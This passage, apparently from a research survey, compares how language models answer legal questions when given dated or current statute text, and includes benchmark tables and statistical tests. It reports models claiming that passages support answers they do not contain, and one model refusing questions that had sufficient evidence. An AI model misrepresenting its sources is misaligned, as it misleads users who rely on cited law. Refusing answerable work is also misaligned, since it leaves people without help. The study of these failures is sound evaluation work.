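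- *Multi-provision pre-amendment* (84): the answer combines several sections, at least one in an older version. An auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million, of which it can recover €1 million under the cap in force at the time. The current cap of €1.5 million would allow the full amount.

Each model answered under four conditions: with no statute text, with web search, and with each of two retrieval methods, *RAG-kNN* and *RAG-ToC*. Both methods used a collection filtered by the as-of date, which software read from the question, and by the statute, which the model named. *RAG-kNN* then ran an embedding search and supplied the sections containing the six closest passages. *RAG-ToC* showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections.

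Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers whose outcome it marked fully correct.

| Questions and model | No text | Web search | RAG-ToC | RAG-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-cutoff** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
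| *Gap in points* | *16* | *17* | *0* | *3* |
| **Pre-amendment** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 81.4 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| *Gap, best to worst* | *14* | *24* | *37* | *28* |
| **Multi-provision** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 39.3 |
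| *Gap, best to worst* | *17* | *35* | *33* | *35* |

Both filtered methods outperformed answering from memory for every model in every group. They nearly eliminated the gap between the two models on post-cutoff questions but roughly doubled it on questions about older law.

DeepSeek v3.2 accounts for the widening. Without DeepSeek, the gap on single-provision questions shrinks from 14 points to between 6 and 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 overtakes ChatGPT-5.2. Refusals explain much of the remaining gap between those two. The prompt told the models to decline when the information was insufficient, and with RAG-ToC, ChatGPT-5.2 declined 15 of the 113 questions while Claude declined one. ChatGPT was right on 84% of the questions it answered, and Claude on 82%. DeepSeek almost never declined and was wrong about half the time. But the models may not have used the same sections, since each chose its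 own statute and, with RAG-ToC, its own sections. The gaps therefore mix differences in searching with differences in reading.

The outcome scores also overstate every assistant's performance, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of post-cutoff questions from memory, but the judge marked none of its reasoning as fully correct. With filtered text, its reasoning was fully correct in 46% to 50% of answers, so about half still had some flaw in the argument.

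Web search helped Claude a great deal, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory alone. Web search was also the only condition with clearly better results on recent law. Questions about the law before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than questions about later law. The difference was small and not statistically significant in the other conditions, so the gap under web search probably comes more from the search results than from the models.

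Prior and colleagues report that removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy on a subset of questions, but they give no figures. The table therefore shows the value of dated statute text over no text, but not how much of that value comes from the dates.

### When the answer is a number to look up

French tax questions show the effect of the version more clearly. Cymbler and colleagues tested 11 models on 209 questions about figures, such as allowances and thresholds, on particular dates. The models averaged 3.0% from memory, 2.7% when given the right article in its current version, and 98.3% when a search selected the version by date. The weakest model scored 95.2% with that search.

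The low scores are partly due to the study's design. Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered incorrectly from memory, and for all but one of them, the current text lacks the correct figure. The high scores are more informative because they show that once the right version is in the prompt, finding a number in it is so easy that models of very different strength perform almost identically. The German questions require the model to find the rule and then decide a case with it, and the models' scores on them still differed.

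### The same sections in two versions

NitiBench+, the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, provides the comparison that the German study lacks. Its full set contains 1,670 cases from three Thai courts in 17 areas of law. Each cited section comes in two versions, the one in force when the court decided and the one current on 1 September 2026. The test also includes a searchable collection of 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 sections. A panel of three language models marks each answer on the ten-point Thai bar scale.

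The team gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had relied on and changed only the version. Scores hardly changed when the text was the same in both versions, as expected. When the legislature had amended a section, using the current text lowered scores by 0.25 points on average. When it had repealed a section, there was no current text to supply, and scores fell by 0.79 points.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then separated amendments that changed the relevant rule from those that changed only the wording. Using the current text did not lower scores on the 331 cases where only the wording had changed, but it lowered them by 0.45 points on the 428 cases where the rule had changed. The size of an edit does not reliably show whether it changed the rule. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "section 115", which removed good-faith buyers' protection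 against one ground for revoking a sale.

These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, and smaller than the French figures might suggest. An amendment often weakens the reasoning for a case's outcome without changing the outcome. On the amended cases, models agreed with the court's verdict 57.6% of the time with the current text and 59.2% with the older one. Stronger models lost more from the wrong version, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, so the right version slightly widened the range of scores across the 13 models, from 3.4 points to 3.8. In the team's 33-model test, which included the leading commercial models, scores ranged from 1.90 to 8.04 even though every prompt contained the right version of the sections the court had used.

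Searching the law in force on the relevant date recovers only part of the loss. When the models had to find the sections themselves, switching from an index of current law to one of the law then in force raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. Models that rarely searched gained nothing. The dated index returned the court's sections only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the current index. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise developers to keep repealed provisions in the index and build the date filter into the search tool instead of asking the model to apply it.

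Of 156,650 Thai decisions, 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Questions about current duties would require an earlier version of a statute much less often than questions taken from old disputes.

### What current text does repair

Retrieval improves many answers even when the index holds no past versions of a statute. Pang and colleagues, who built the Chinese search system Legal-R1, separately analyzed 500 requests for the exact text of a provision and found that adding retrieval raised the score on 364 of them. They don't report how many of the other 136 scored worse.

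In two of their examples, retrieval corrected different kinds of error. When asked for Article 14 of the consumer protection law, the model without retrieval recalled an older version that lacked the clause protecting personal information. With retrieval, it gave the current version. When asked for Article 36 of the law on sole proprietorships, the model without retrieval recited Article 32 instead, and retrieval corrected that too.

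Neither repair helps when a dispute predates an amendment. Pang and colleagues' collection contains the 296 laws now active, so a consumer with a complaint governed by the old Article 14 would get the new version. The collection does record effective dates, which a system could use to warn that a text took effect after the events in question, but the system would have no older text to offer.

### Two copies of "the same statute"

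Suppose two assistants cover the BGB, but one holds only today's section 574b and the other holds every version since 2005. If the tenant asks both about the email of 20 December 2024, the first may well say that the objection was valid and the second that it was not. We can't tell from this disagreement which model reads law better. Even if both assistants hold every version, they can still disagree if they treat different dates in the question as the relevant one.

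Uploading a current copy of the code to both assistants would not help the December tenant. Both may then answer that the email was enough, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

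## What different models do with the same retrieved passages

Two assistants can have the right version of a provision and still give their models different passages. To isolate the model's effect, researchers run the search once, save the results and put the same text into every model's prompt with the same instructions. Current models then differ very little on short factual questions, but only when the saved passages contain the answer.

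### When passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of sufficient context. The text supplied with a question is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

The model may combine facts from different passages but may not add a connection that none of them contains. Text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another sentence mentions Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille. By the same standard, the Texas rule that landlords must refund a deposit within 30 days is insufficient on its own, because it refers to an exception in another section without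 stating it.

The definition does not require *A′* to be right, so it can be used on live questions that don't have a reference answer yet. It also allows outdated text, such as the old copy of California's deposit section, to count as sufficient. Scoring a system against reference answers requires a stricter definition of *sufficient evidence* as passages that contain every fact needed for the right answer.

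### Why a high similarity score does not show that the answer is there

A high similarity score means only that a passage resembles the question, and a search returns its top *k* passages whether or not the collection holds an answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, give the example of a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director and another describes an award the film won in 2019. Both are on topic, but neither gives a year of birth.

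Chen and colleagues measured how well word overlap between a question and a passage shows whether the passage can answer it. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, overlap separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where guessing scores 0.5. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage. Near misses like these are common in statutes, where neighbouring sections share most of their vocabulary. GPT-6 Luna, a strong model, did better at spotting them but still missed many, averaging 0.784 across six datasets when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient.

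Retrieved passages can omit part of what the question asks for, or discuss the topic without answering the question. The answer can also be spread over several passages, so that the rest are insufficient if one is missing. This is especially likely in law because of chains of definitions and cross-references.

### The MexRegQA audit

*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) shows how much these gaps can distort a comparison. The test has 192 questions in Mexican Spanish, 182 on Mexican financial regulation and ten on foreign and international rules such as the Basel capital ratios. Most ask for a fact in an official text, such as a deadline, a monetary threshold or the authority responsible. One reference answer is a fine of 100 to 1,000 days' salary.

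An embedding search over about 64,000 passages kept at most three per question, each with a similarity score of at least 0.65. The team excluded one question because of a defect in the collection. Of the remaining 191, 135 had at least one passage and so counted as "covered", and 56 had none. Hu and colleagues already had reason to doubt that "covered" meant the passages contained the answer, because a change to an earlier version of the search had raised coverage from 25 to 44 of 50 questions but changed the number with the answer in the retrieved text by only one.

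They therefore had AI agents compare the passages for every covered question with the facts in its reference answer. The agents had to quote the supporting text, and software confirmed that every quotation appeared in the passages. When an agent reported missing evidence, a second agent tried to disprove the report but never succeeded.

| What the passages contained | Covered questions |
|---|---|
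| Every fact in the reference answer | 98 |
| Some of the facts | 13 |
| None of the facts | 22 |
| Set aside because the question itself was defective | 2 |

So 35 of the 135 covered questions, or 26%, lacked full evidence.

This had distorted scores in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had failed the same 16 covered questions, and for 13 of them the passages lacked the answer. Several of those 13 asked about Mexico's interbank interest rate, and the search had returned rate notices for the wrong date. On another question, the reference answer was out of date, and the models had lost the point for giving the current figure. The remaining two were the defective questions. On nine questions with no evidence in the passages, at least one model had answered correctly from memory, and the old score had counted this as successful use of evidence.

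### Eleven models with the same text

Hu and colleagues gave the saved passages to eleven models and prompted them to always answer. Three other language model runs judged the answers by majority vote. The table shows correct answers on the 98 questions with sufficient evidence, on the same 98 closed-book, and on the 56 for which the search had found nothing.

| Model | Sufficient evidence (of 98) | Same questions, closed-book (of 98) | No passages found (of 56) |
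|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98 | not comparable | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 22 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 33 | 38 |
| Kimi-K3 | 98 | 36 | 34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 | 24 | 25 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 97 | 28 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97 | 31 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 24 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 16 | 19 |

With sufficient evidence, seven models got every question right and the lowest score was 95. Using a newer model in the same family made no difference, whether from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 or from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and neither did using the most expensive Claude model, which costs about ten times as much as the cheapest.

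Memory can't explain these scores, because ten of the models got only 16 to 36 of the same 98 questions right without the passages. This is therefore a much better test of whether models use the supplied text than the Polish exam in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, which a model could mostly answer from memory.

The models' wording still varied. When Hu and colleagues reran a model on the same prompts, at most 30% of its answers were identical character for character. But in repeated runs of two models, no verdict changed on the 98 questions, while across the whole test 3% of one model's verdicts and 8% of the other's changed.

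On the 56 questions without passages, scores ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. This group includes all ten foreign and international questions, which tend to be easier. Without those ten, scores still ranged from about 24% to 87%. The same eleven models can therefore score almost the same or very differently, depending on what the search found.

### What the exact McNemar test measures

When two models answer the same questions, it is natural to compare them question by question. The exact McNemar test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and tests whether they favor one model more than chance would explain. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that was right on any such question.

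Let *b* be the number of questions that only the first model got right, and *c* the number that only the second got right. With *n* = *b* + *c*, and *m* the smaller of the two, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

Hu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the baseline. It got all 98 questions right and gpt-oss-120b missed three, so *n* is 3, *m* is 0 and p = 2/8 = 0.25, the probability that a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row. Five misses would have given p = 0.0625, and six would have given 0.031. A model therefore had to miss six of the 98 questions, about 6%, to be significantly worse than the baseline at the usual threshold of 0.05.

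On all 135 covered questions, the same test gives a very different picture. Claude Fable 5 alone was right on 12 and Qwen3.6-27B alone on one, so

p = 2 × (1 + 13) / 2¹³ = 0.003

Fable's apparent win disappeared after the audit. All 13 disagreements were on questions that Hu and colleagues removed. On the 98 that remained, the two models never disagreed, and p rose to 1.

Eleven models make 55 possible pairs, and removing the defective questions changed the result for 14 of them. All 14 differences had been significant and none remained so. Ten of them were Fable 5's leads over each of the other ten models. Llama-4-Maverick had trailed three models and Claude Haiku 4.5 had trailed one. (Hu and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so those last four, with p-values between 0.012 and 0.039, could have been chance anyway.)

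The result changed because nearly all the disagreements were on the 37 questions that the team removed, 35 for lack of full evidence and two for other defects. The smaller number of questions doesn't explain the change by itself, because questions on which two models agree carry no weight in the test.

Fable's lead reflected a real difference. It answered 127 of the 135 covered questions correctly, compared with Qwen's 116. It also answered 50 of 56 correctly without passages, which suggests that it knows more financial regulation. That knowledge would help someone who only wants right answers. But the lead is not evidence that Fable reads supplied passages better, and a compliance officer could not check the extra answers against the text on the screen.

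### When the evidence is partial or missing

Differences reappear when some of the evidence is missing. On the 13 questions with partial evidence, Qwen3.6-27B got 12 right and Llama-4-Maverick got seven. With these questions added to the 98, Llama scored significantly lower than Qwen, at 104 against 110 out of 111 (p = 0.031). Models that scored well on the 13 presumably remembered the missing fact or benefited from a lenient judge.

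To see what models do in this situation, Hu and colleagues classified the responses of nine models to the 35 questions with partial or no evidence:

| Response | Share of 314 responses |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the passages supported an answer they did not contain | 38% |
| Answered correctly from memory | 29% |
| Answered wrongly from memory | 25% |
| Declined to answer | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 claimed false support least often, seven times. Llama-4-Maverick declined most often, 12 times, even though the prompt required an answer every time. Several open-weight models never declined. AI agents assigned these labels and nobody has checked them by hand, so these figures are only a rough guide.

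That prompt must account for some of the low rate of *abstention*, meaning declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested how much difference one instruction can make. Each question had three parts, and the supplied material usually covered only one or two of them. For one question about UK immigration, the material stated that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care as the main visa holder. It did not explain what the surcharge covers, so it is tempting to conclude that care is free for the whole family.

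With no instruction about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added two instructions, to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question it didn't cover, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Standing instructions can therefore make two assistants answer differently even when they receive identical passages.

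In the remaining errors, models tended to overstate the material, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Reading "may" in a statute as "must" would be the same kind of error. These errors are hard to catch because the answer cites the right passage and sounds close to it.

An instruction to abstain doesn't always work this well. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and mid-sized models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. Qwen3-14B, one of the two most cautious models, also refused to answer 27% of the questions that did have sufficient evidence. The results probably differ largely because Mohammadi's material left out whole topics, while Chen and colleagues used passages that came close to an answer.

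Near misses have the same effect with legal passages. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) took Butler and Butler's 100 questions on Victorian criminal law and removed the passages that could answer them. With random passages from the same judges' guide in their place, four open-weight models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time. The rate dropped to 74% with the closest matches from a keyword search, and one of the embedding searches gave almost the same result. A good search engine that narrowly misses the right passage can therefore mislead a model more than a bad one. The gap in groundedness that Butler and Butler found between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their weaker retrievers fits this pattern, since models differ in how readily they supply an answer that the passages lack.

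Partial evidence can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) reports that on questions requiring a chain of three facts, a model given the first two reached a confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6% of the time. Korean fire-safety law contains similar chains, and a model given only the first links may answer rather than abstain.

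Simply supplying text can make models decline fewer questions. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Retrieval raised overall accuracy, so some of the extra answers were right, but many were wrong. On a set of difficult questions with insufficient evidence, Gemini answered 40% incorrectly and GPT-4o 15%.

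### An 11-point lead that came from the wrapper

A *wrapper* is software that surrounds a model and adds its own instructions and rules for when to answer. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 inside an agent wrapper that allowed it to abstain. Fable appeared to beat a Claude Sonnet model by 11 points on the covered questions (p ≈ 0.00006), but the lead disappeared on the 98 questions with sufficient evidence. The researchers traced Fable's wins to differences in abstention on questions with defective evidence.

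The wrapper may have affected closed-book results too. Inside it, Fable 5 answered 65 of the 98 questions correctly from memory and Claude Opus 5 answered 54, compared with 16 to 36 for the models tested without it. Those two are also among the strongest models, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the wrapper. The table therefore omits Fable's closed-book figure.

Each commercial assistant puts its own wrapper around the model, so if one outscores another by 11 points, the reason may be a better model or just a different policy on when to answer.

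### How far the near-perfect scores extend

The MexRegQA result applies to a narrow kind of task. Each question came with at most three passages, with a median total length of about 5,600 characters, or roughly two pages, and models had to find facts rather than decide disputes. *GPBam* (2026) reports that supplying the relevant provisions added only two to six points when models had to write long German legal opinions. Hu and colleagues also tested no very small models, which might well do worse even on questions like those in MexRegQA.

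The way they selected the 98 questions may also have favored high scores. They defined the group after seeing earlier results, and the agents could see which models had failed each question while judging the evidence. If agents were more likely to find fault with the passages when models had failed, the audit would have removed hard questions along with defective ones. The checks on quotations only reduce this risk. Eight of the eleven models ran only after the audit and scored about as well, but they answered the same questions, so an easier selection would have raised their scores too. A new audit by people who cannot see the models' answers would show whether the selection raised the scores.

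Three models scored the answers, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, were also among the models being tested. Hu and colleagues tried to check the scores against human ratings, but a coauthor had struggled to understand many of the questions and had skipped three of the 40 answers, yet the returned file contained ratings for those three. They withdrew the result, so there is no valid measure of how well their judges agree with people.

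In Mohammadi's study, the difference between models depended on which model judged the responses. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, Haiku's own responses handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama's handled 44%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%, and the difference disappeared. The choice of judge probably matters less when the answer is a single date or amount, but it still matters for partial evidence, where the labels depend on fine distinctions.

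The tied scores also do not prove that the models are equivalent. A model that scores 98 out of 98 could still have a true error rate of nearly 4% on similar questions, based on the 95% confidence interval. Showing equivalence requires a separate test, and gpt-oss-120b did not pass the one that Hu and colleagues ran.

Joren and colleagues had found many more errors despite sufficient evidence. They chose 115 difficult questions from general-knowledge tests and judged by hand that 63 of them came with sufficient text. Converted from percentages to counts, the results on those 63 were:

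| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 2 | 16 |

The top three models differed by at most two correct answers, but Claude gave two wrong answers while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nine. The difference in wrong answers matters more to a lawyer than the number correct, because a wrong answer, unlike a refusal, may not prompt further research.

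Joren and colleagues examined errors across their datasets and found that some models had failed to combine facts or do the necessary arithmetic. In other cases the source text contradicted the reference answer, so the model may have read the source correctly and still been marked wrong. They could not identify the cause of many of the remaining errors.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer such errors on some tests. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports accuracy near 100% for leading models on artificial questions that require two facts, even with up to a million characters of text. But *VELD-QA* (2026), which tests models on long documents with charts and other visual material, still finds large differences between them. It compares giving models only the pages they need with giving them three retrieved pages that include all of those. The extra material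 lowered the scores of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra by between 1.9 and 4.2 points, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 26. In 87% of the Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. In a legal answer, a citation to the right provision would be equally weak evidence that the model had read it correctly.

The test by Franzone and colleagues is the closest legal counterpart to MexRegQA, but its results are much less uniform. When the four models were given only the passage that supported the answer, they attempted an answer 81.2% of the time, and only 67.2% of all their responses were correct, complete and fully supported. Adding nine passages on similar subjects, found by an embedding search, reduced the share of responses that met all three criteria to between 54.5% and 57.5%, depending on the search.

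Franzone and colleagues also compared the four models' responses in pairs. Three versions of the test included the supporting passage and nine others in the prompt, which gave 1,800 pairs of responses to identical prompts. In 610 pairs, about a third, only one model answered. Among pairs in which both models answered and the passages supported both answers equally well, only 56 differed in correctness. The models' responses differed much more often on whether the passages allowed an answer than on what the answer was.

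One question was whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. Under the retrieved passage, the court *may* excuse potential jurors if satisfied that they cannot consider the case impartially. One response was no, because the court may excuse a juror but doesn't have to. Another, from the same passage, was that the context was insufficient to answer. The models in the Mexican test seldom had to draw an inference like this, and their prompt did not allow them to decline. Both differences probably contributed to their higher scores.

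## Applying the same provisions to a set of facts

In the Mexican test, a provision usually stated the answer, and models that received the provision scored almost identically. But most people who consult a lawyer bring facts that no provision mentions. Answering them requires spotting the legal issue, choosing the rule that governs it, testing each condition of the rule against the facts, checking for exceptions and working out the result. Two models given the same passages can differ at any of these steps.

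Suppose a Texas tenant worked from home for three years, and the wheels of her office chair wore the varnish off the floor. The issue is whether the landlord may deduct $400 from her deposit for the repair. Section 92.104 prohibits deductions for normal wear and tear, which section 92.001 defines as deterioration that results from the intended use of a dwelling, but not from the tenant's negligence, carelessness, accident or abuse.

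One reader reasons that sitting at a desk is an ordinary use of a home, so the landlord must return the $400. Another reasons that rolling a hard-wheeled chair over bare varnish for three years without a mat was careless, so the exclusion applies and the landlord may keep it. Both could quote the right sections word for word, but they differ on whether the facts amount to carelessness. Rereading the sections won't settle that, though a court decision about a similar floor might.

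### Missed issues and wrong conclusions

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) uses Korean court judgments to separate two ways models go wrong. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the claim at the top and the issues it depends on below. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued for payment after a death. They could win only if the death was an insured accident, meaning one that was sudden, fortuitous and external.

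EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, never listed those three conditions, so its analysis missed the issues. OpenAI's o3 misjudged one of them by concluding from a paramedic's report that the person had choked to death. Across the test cases, a model that made either kind of error was much more likely to be wrong about the larger issue above.

GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models, with 5.71 out of 10. Half of the points were for predicting the court's order. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored only about 0.4 points higher when given ten retrieved statutes and precedents for each case. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

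### Eighty-one German exam cases

*GPBam* is the most thorough test of how much statutory text helps when a model must carry out all these steps. Its 81 public-law cases come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the German state examination. The facts of a case average 924 words and cite about four provisions. The reference solution averages 7,080 words and cites about 52, so the model has to identify most of the governing law itself. The model must write a *Gutachten*, a formal opinion that takes each issue in turn, sets out the legal requirements, applies them to the facts and states a conclusion.

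Three language models marked each opinion against the reference solution on a scale from 0 to 100, and the median mark was the opinion's score. Without any statutory text, 32 models scored between 4.81 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 76.42 (Claude Opus 5). Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.10, the rest scored below 44, and half of the models scored about 30 or lower. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run inside an agent wrapper, which may account for part of its lead.

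The opinions omitted many relevant provisions. They cited 14.5 provisions on average, just over half of which also appeared in the reference solution. To address the omissions, the researchers tried supplying the missing provisions to seven open-weight models.

The researchers built a collection of 113,362 federal and Bavarian provisions and searched it in eight ways. Some settings merged keyword and embedding search and passed 10 or 50 passages to the model, and one added a reranker. Others had a model name the provisions it expected to need, which software then looked up. Two used headnotes (short summaries of court decisions), either as text for the prompt or as a source of citations to follow. The settings found between 3.5% and 23.9% of the provisions in the reference solutions. The oracle condition supplied all of those that the collection held, or 91.3%.

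| Model | Score with no text | Change across the eight retrieval settings | Score with oracle | Gain with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | −1.0 to +4.1 | 47.9 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | −0.7 to +3.4 | 38.3 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | −2.1 to +2.0 | 32.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | +0.4 to +2.5 | 35.3 | +4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8 | −1.3 to +2.6 | 35.6 | +5.9 |
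| Magistral Small | 23.3 | −1.9 to −0.5 | 25.9 | +2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | −2.5 to +0.9 | 25.2 | +3.2 |

Giving the models nearly all of the relevant law raised their scores by two to six points but barely changed their order. gpt-oss-120b moved from fifth to third, narrowly passing the two Qwen models, and the other four kept their places. The scores also spread out slightly. The gap between first and last grew from 21.8 points to 22.7, and the standard deviation of the seven scores rose from 7.15 to 7.73. Even with the oracle, the best of the seven scored 19 points lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash had from memory.

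Ordinary retrieval helped less, and for three of the models (Qwen3-Next and the two from Mistral) no setting produced a statistically significant gain. The same passages could also affect two models differently. The setting that found the most provisions raised DeepSeek's score by 4.1 points, but Gemma scored 0.7 points lower with it than with no text.

Part of the explanation is that models used only some of what they received. In the oracle condition, no model cited more than 41.4% of the provisions in the reference solutions. But citing more of these provisions doesn't guarantee a much better opinion. When Qwen3-Next went from citing 15% of them to 41%, its score rose by only 2.2 points.

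The researchers also tested which part of the oracle text mattered, using DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b. The gains disappeared when they supplied only the names of the provisions, so the models had benefited from the wording. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b got nearly the whole benefit of the full set from the ten provisions that a reference solution cited most often. The prompts with statutory text carried somewhat different instructions from those without it, but the names-only result suggests that the instructions alone made little difference.

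All seven models are open-weight and scored below 44 without help, and the two leaders were not among them. How the provisions would affect a stronger model is therefore still unclear. A model that already reasons well about German law might benefit more from them, or might know them so well that it gains nothing.

### Why reciting the law goes with writing better opinions

In a second test, the same 32 models had to reproduce provisions word for word, given only a name such as "VwGO § 154" (a section of the code of administrative court procedure). The score measures how much of the official wording a model reproduces in the right order. Models that scored higher on the 100 provisions cited most often in the reference solutions also tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

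To compute a rank correlation, one ranks the *n* models on each test, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have one of about 0. With 32 models, a correlation of 0.92 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by three or four places.

Supplying the statutes did not close most of the gap, so a lack of statutory knowledge is probably not the main reason models write poor opinions. The abilities to recite statutes and to apply them more likely have a common source. Training data with a lot of German legal writing would contain the statutes together with the judgments, commentaries and model answers that show how lawyers apply them. A model trained on it would then be good at both reciting and reasoning, without the first ability causing the second.

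General ability explains some of the link between recitation and opinion scores, since a general index of model capability also correlates with opinion scores, at 0.85. But it can't explain all of the link, which remains strong (0.75) after adjusting for that index. There are also clear exceptions, such as Mistral Large and GPT-5 mini, which scored 56 and 22 on recitation but 37.8 and 34.8 on opinions.

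### Calculating tax with the statute in the prompt

Tax questions test more cleanly how well a model applies rules, because the rules lead to a single number. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested 12 models on SARA, a public set of short cases about American tax law. Every prompt included all the statutes. One group of questions asked whether a statement about a case was true, for instance whether someone qualified as a dependent. The other asked how much tax a person owed, and only the exact amount counted as correct.

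The researchers then repeated the test with the work divided between the model and a solver. The model only translated the facts of the case into Prolog, a programming language for logic. The solver combined those facts with statutes that people had already translated into Prolog, and calculated the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, and the gap across all 12.

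| Model | Yes/no, model alone | Tax owed, model alone | Yes/no, with solver | Tax owed, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9 | 81.3 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8 | 82.3 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 69.8 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 41.7 | 83.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 8.3 | 81.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 10.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
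| *Gap, best to worst of 12* | *11* | *74* | *6* | *16* |

With the same statutes in every prompt, the models' scores were within 11 points of each other on yes/no questions but 74 points apart on the amount of tax. Moving the calculation to the solver cut the 74-point gap to 16. GPT-4o's score rose from 10% to 82%, so most of its errors must have come from carrying out the rules rather than from misreading the facts.

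The solver did not always help, and every model did worse on the yes/no questions with it. It also gave the models a shared interpretation as well as a shared text, because someone had already decided what the statutes meant and how their conditions fit together. Two assistants that only search the same tax code are not given a shared interpretation.

SARA has been public since 2020, and some models had evidently seen it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case among close paraphrases. After an adjustment for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. The researchers therefore wrote new versions of SARA by changing the amounts in the cases, the numbers in the statutes, or both. Each prompt contained the altered statutes, so a model that worked from the supplied text should have done as well as before.

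When both the cases and the statutes changed, GPT-5.1's score on the amount of tax fell from 82% to 66%, Claude Opus 4's from 49% to 34%, and GPT-5's from 80% to 74%. On the yes/no questions that involve numbers, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% while GPT-4o stayed at 80%, so the older and weaker model scored higher.

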